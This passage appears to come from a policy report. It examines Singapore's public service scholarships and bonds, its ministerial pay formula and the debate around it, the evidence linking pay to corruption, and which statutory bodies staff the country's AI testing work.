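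Permanent staff would also remember what they had learned. A reservist who finds the fault in the grid's model returns to her company a few weeks later, and the people who remain may not know the reason for an odd temporary repair. Written reports and regular exercises would preserve some of that knowledge. Permanent staff have to retain the rest, as well as brief the newcomers and check their work. When the think tank wrote its report, CAISI had slightly over 20 people. If a crisis brought in 60 reservists, each permanent employee would have about three newcomers to look after, and nobody would be free to test the next model.

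## Singapore's scholarships and high public salaries

Singapore's government recruits many of its future senior officials at about 18, before banks and technology companies can offer them jobs. It pays for their degrees and requires several years of work in return. Those who reach the most senior posts earn some of the highest public salaries in the world. Admirers often attribute Singapore's reputation for competent administration to these policies, though most of the government's AI specialists seem to be recruited in other ways.

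### A degree in return for six years' work

The Public Service Commission (PSC) awards the best-known of these scholarships. The colonial government founded the PSC in 1951 to prevent patronage, keep party politics out of appointments and bring more local people into the civil service, its chairman said in *Opening Address by Mr Lee Tzu Yang* (Lee, 2026). In 1969 the PSC held more than 20,000 interviews, but ministries now do most of their own hiring, and the PSC concentrates on scholarships and senior posts.

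Most recipients win the award before university, though some apply during their degree or after it. The Public Service Commission (PSC) considers exam results, school reports, community work and a personal statement, and an interview panel looks for leadership and resilience. The PSC's *Annual Report 2025* lists 61 awards that year: 22 for general administration, 29 for professions such as engineering, law and teaching, nine for the armed forces and police, and one for a master's degree. Fifty-three of the recipients went abroad, mostly to Britain and the United States.

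In exchange, the student signs a bond, a promise to work for the government for a fixed period. The bond lasts six years after a degree in an English-speaking country, five after one elsewhere abroad and four after one in Singapore, according to the Public Service Commission (PSC)'s *What is the study duration and bond period for the PSC scholarships?* Someone who accepts at 18 and spends four years at an American university will be about 28 when the bond ends. Military service counts for five or ten months of the bond, but everyone must work at least three and a half years so that the PSC can judge whether they suit the job.

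A scholar who leaves early must repay the value of the scholarship, with an allowance for the years already served. Suppose the degree cost S$400,000 and she leaves after two years of a six-year bond. If the allowance is proportional, she owes about S$267,000, and interest could add a lot to that. For bonds it manages, Nanyang Technological University charges 10% compound interest, which doubles a debt in just over seven years, and can also pursue the people who guaranteed the bond, according to its *Non-Fulfilment of Bond Obligations*. The PSC's terms may differ.

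Few scholars break their bonds. Ministries and other public bodies awarded an average of 450 scholarships a year between 2014 and 2023, and about 24 recipients a year, or roughly one in twenty, left early, ten of them while still studying. Chan Chun Sing, the minister in charge of the public service, gave these figures in a written reply to parliament, *Termination of scholarship bonds by Government scholarship recipients* (Chan, 2025). Because leaving is so expensive, the low rate is weak evidence of whether scholars like the work. The share who stay for five years after their bond ends would be more informative.

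The most ambitious scholars hope to join the Administrative Service, a small corps of officials who move between ministries and fill many of the top posts. The government stopped appointing new graduates to it in 2003, and candidates generally have to work elsewhere in the public service first. By the end of 2022 about nine in ten members had entered this way, up from three in four a decade earlier, according to Chan's *Breakdown of officers in administrative services by background* (2023). Scholars chosen for their promise at school are therefore assessed again on their work. The PSC found only 17 candidates suitable in 2025.

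### Pay tied to the top 1,000 earners

Singapore ties its ministers' pay to the incomes of its 1,000 highest-earning citizens. The formula takes the median income of this group and subtracts 40% to reflect the sacrifice expected of people in public life (Chan, 2026, *Ministerial Statement by Coordinating Minister for Public Services, Mr Chan Chun Sing*). An independent committee reviewed the formula in 2026 and kept it, but updated the income figures for the first time since 2012.

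| Step | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Median income of the top 1,000 earners | About S$3 million |
| Benchmark for a minister at the lowest full grade, after the 40% discount | S$1.8 million |
| Permitted range for that grade (75% to 125%) | S$1.35–2.25 million |
| Benchmark for the next grade (1.3 times the first) | S$2.34 million |
| Prime minister (twice the first) | S$3.6 million |

About 65% of the S$1.8 million benchmark is fixed. The other 35%, or S$630,000, depends on the minister's performance and on national unemployment, economic growth, and the incomes of middle and lower earners.

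The government gave ministers a rise of up to 9% from 15 October 2026, rather than moving them straight from the previous benchmark of S$1.1 million to the new one. The rise would take a minister on S$1.1 million to about S$1.2 million. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong expected most ministers at the lowest grade to reach about S$1.35 million by the end of the government's term, and promised to donate his own increase for five years. According to Reuters' *Singapore PM proposes big salary increase for ministers* (2026), Singapore's ministers were already the best paid in the world, and the median worker earned S$5,775 a month. A minister on S$1.2 million a year earns about 17 times as much as that worker.

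The formula covers politicians, not civil servants. A 1994 government white paper set private-sector benchmarks for both ministers and senior officials, but their pay has since diverged. The government raised civil service pay in 2014, 2022 and August 2026, by 2% to 14% each time, to close gaps with the market. Some senior permanent secretaries, the officials who run ministries, now earn more than the ministers they advise.

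Singapore's leaders have defended high pay on similar grounds for over 50 years. When Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister, raised ministers' salaries in 1970, he wanted to recruit Hon Sui Sen, the head of a bank, as finance minister. He told parliament that Singapore could not "rely on people who are willing to make inordinate sacrifices", as Wong (2026) recalled in *PM Lawrence Wong on Government's Response to 2026 Review of Salaries*. Chan described a more modest aim. He said pay should ensure that capable people are "not deterred", and that anyone who wanted the job mainly for the money was the wrong person. Chan and Wong both defend what they call a clean wage, with no hidden perks. Wong said that politicians elsewhere often accept a low salary and collect larger rewards after they leave office.

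Wong's account of his recruiting gives only limited support to the case for higher pay. Before the 2025 election he approached chief executives and other business leaders who earned several times a minister's salary, and all of them refused. None gave pay as the reason, though people may be reluctant to say so to a prime minister. The senior permanent secretaries he approached also refused, though for some of them the salary would have been similar. Wong did persuade some younger officials to enter politics before the pay rise. Higher pay may matter most to people like them, who have mortgages and children but do not yet earn millions.

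### Whether pay and prestige made the difference

Singapore began building an honest civil service long before it paid high salaries. The PSC dates from 1951, the Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau from 1952 and a strict anti-corruption law from 1960. When Transparency International, a campaign group, published its first index of perceived corruption in 1995, Singapore came third of 41 countries. The pay formula was only a year old by then, so it can hardly explain that result, though earlier pay rises may have helped.

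Singapore cut ministers' pay by 36% in 2012 and left the salary benchmark unchanged until 2026, while other people's incomes rose. The corruption index for 2024 still ranked it the third least corrupt country. This is weak evidence that clean government doesn't depend on high salaries, because ministers remained very well paid, civil servants got raises, and the effects of poorer recruitment might take 20 years to show. But Denmark, which ranked first, pays its ministers far less, so a country can have clean government without Singapore's salaries.

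Research on pay and corruption in other countries is mixed. Caroline Van Rijckeghem and Beatrice Weder, in *Bureaucratic Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (2001), found less corruption in developing countries that paid civil servants better relative to manufacturing workers, but this may be because well-run countries can afford better pay. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (2015), Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang found that after Ghana doubled police salaries in 2010, officers demanded larger bribes from lorry drivers. Higher pay may achieve little unless offenders are also caught, as they were in Singapore.

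Singapore's small size also makes it easier to run. The government has no states or provinces to negotiate with, and an official can visit almost any housing estate or port in an afternoon. But plenty of small countries are badly governed, so size can only be part of the explanation.

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed since 1959, which may matter more. A government that expects to be in office in 15 years has good reason to pay for an 18-year-old's education, and its officials seldom see a new government abandon their work. The US government closed several of its recruitment schemes within months of a change of president. Long rule also made it easier to approve salaries that voters disliked. But parties in many countries have used decades in power to enrich themselves, and weak opposition makes this harder to detect.

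These conditions developed together, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. Most plausibly, high pay and prestige helped Singapore keep able people in a system that already promoted on merit and punished corruption. A country without such a system would probably gain less from copying the salaries. The field experiments in Mexico and Zambia are better evidence that pay and career prospects can change who applies, though only for much lower-ranking jobs.

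### Who wins the scholarships, and who resents the salaries

Critics say the scholarships reward children who already have advantages. Of the three students who won the President's Scholarship, the most prestigious award, in 2025, two came from Raffles Institution and one from Hwa Chong Institution, both highly selective schools. Three people are too few to prove much, but the record for Malay students is stronger evidence. Teo, then deputy prime minister, said in a reply titled *Number of Public Service Commission (PSC) scholarships* that only six Malay students won PSC scholarships between 2004 and 2013. If the PSC made about 60 awards a year, as it did in 2025, that would be 1% of the total, while Malays are about 13% of Singapore's residents.

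Teo replied that the PSC chose on merit, had no quotas and encouraged students from all backgrounds to apply. Kenneth Paul Tan, a Singaporean political scientist, had questioned this kind of answer in *Meritocracy and Elitism in a Global City* (2008), arguing that a contest which ignores unequal starting points can become a defence of the people who win it. The PSC has since widened its search. Its 74 recipients in 2026 came from 15 schools and colleges, and 11 of them received their awards during or after their degree. Without figures on family income, outsiders cannot tell whether the intake has become less privileged or only comes from more schools.

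Resentment of ministers' pay has changed policy at least once. The government cut their pay in 2012 to calm public discontent, according to The Star's *Ministers to get more pay* (2026), and it declined a rise that a committee recommended in 2017. CNA's *Opposition parties criticise ministerial pay hike* (2026) reported that three opposition parties without seats in parliament argued in 2026 that pay should not be the main reason for public service. They also cited S. Iswaran, a former transport minister who went to prison in 2024 for accepting valuable gifts and obstructing justice. His salary did not stop him, although his conviction also suggests that the authorities will prosecute a minister.

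The Workers' Party, the main opposition in parliament, accepted the 9% rise but not the formula. The party would tie ministers' pay to that of a senior public servant, setting a benchmark of S$1.08 million, according to The Straits Times' *A less contentious debate on ministerial pay gives PAP more room* (2026). Its leader, Pritam Singh, also wanted the government to publish what ministers at the lowest full grade actually receive. That would be an easy improvement to a system whose defenders stress its openness. Several nominated members of parliament, who belong to no party, questioned the comparison with the top 1,000 earners. Some proposed longer-term goals for ministers' bonuses, according to CNA's *Political salary debate* (2026). Bonuses based on this year's growth do little to reward ministers for preventing a disaster ten years from now.

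Wong answered that there would never be a convenient time to raise political pay. Chan pointed out that the benchmark had risen by about 3.6% a year since the last update, more slowly than the median worker's wages, which had grown by 4.3% a year. Both are fair points, but the benchmark still rose by S$700,000, about ten times the median worker's annual earnings.

Critics also say the Administrative Service favours generalists. An official who spends two or three years in each ministry learns how the whole government works, but may never know housing finance or computer security as well as the people she manages. The government has responded by creating more specialist routes, including PSC scholarships for engineers and a leadership programme with separate tracks. Seventeen of the 61 scholars of 2025 chose engineering or computing.

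### Where the AI specialists come from

Singapore keeps most of its technical work on AI outside the Administrative Service. Statutory boards, which are public bodies with their own legal powers and staff, do much of it, and a university does some.

| Body | AI work | Example from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | Guidance and testing tools for companies | A governance framework for AI agents (January 2026) |
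| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research on how to test AI | Part of a joint test of agents with other countries' institutes (2025) |
| Government Technology Agency (GovTech) | Building and testing the government's own AI tools | LionGuard 2, a filter for harmful text in local languages (2025) |
| Cyber Security Agency | Advice on protecting AI systems | Draft guidance on securing agents (October 2025) |

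In 2025 IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation also ran a trial in which 16 specialist firms tested AI applications at 17 organisations. The trial found that organisations could rarely rely on ready-made test data and had to work out which failures mattered in their own setting. Such testing is useful to a hospital or bank that wants to use AI, but it differs from AISI's work on frontier models before release. IMDA's framework for AI agents is voluntary, so its staff do not have to prepare cases against developers, whereas staff at the EU AI Office may have to.

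Scholarships can supply only a few of the specialists these bodies need. The PSC awarded 14 engineering scholarships in 2025. They cover three fields, and "ICT & Smart Systems" is the closest to AI, according to Scholars' Choice's *PSC Scholarship (Engineering)*. If the awards were split equally, fewer than five people a year would enter that field, and most of the 2025 recipients will still be students in 2028. GovTech, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency also offer a joint bonded scholarship, but GovTech alone employs a few thousand people and has to recruit most of them directly, as graduates or experienced engineers. The PSC's figures do not show how many former scholars work on AI. Former scholars may be more common among the managers of these bodies than among the people who run the tests.

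The Singapore AI Safety Institute is based at NTU's Digital Trust Centre, so its researchers can work for the university instead of joining the civil service. A university can recruit abroad and offer an academic career, so it avoids some of the obstacles the EU AI Office faces. Working there also puts researchers further from ministers and classified information than their counterparts at AISI are.

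These AI evaluators' pay is much harder to find out than a minister's, because it can't be worked out from the ministerial formula or the civil service raises. Wong described how a statutory board can pay for scarce skills. When he ran the Energy Market Authority, it had to build a liquefied natural gas terminal, which nobody on the staff had done before. He found an expert and offered him far more than Wong himself earned as chief executive, despite the personnel department's worries. The expert built up a team and finished the terminal on time and within budget. An AI testing body could use the same freedom to pay a leading evaluator more than her director, which most civil service pay scales make very difficult.
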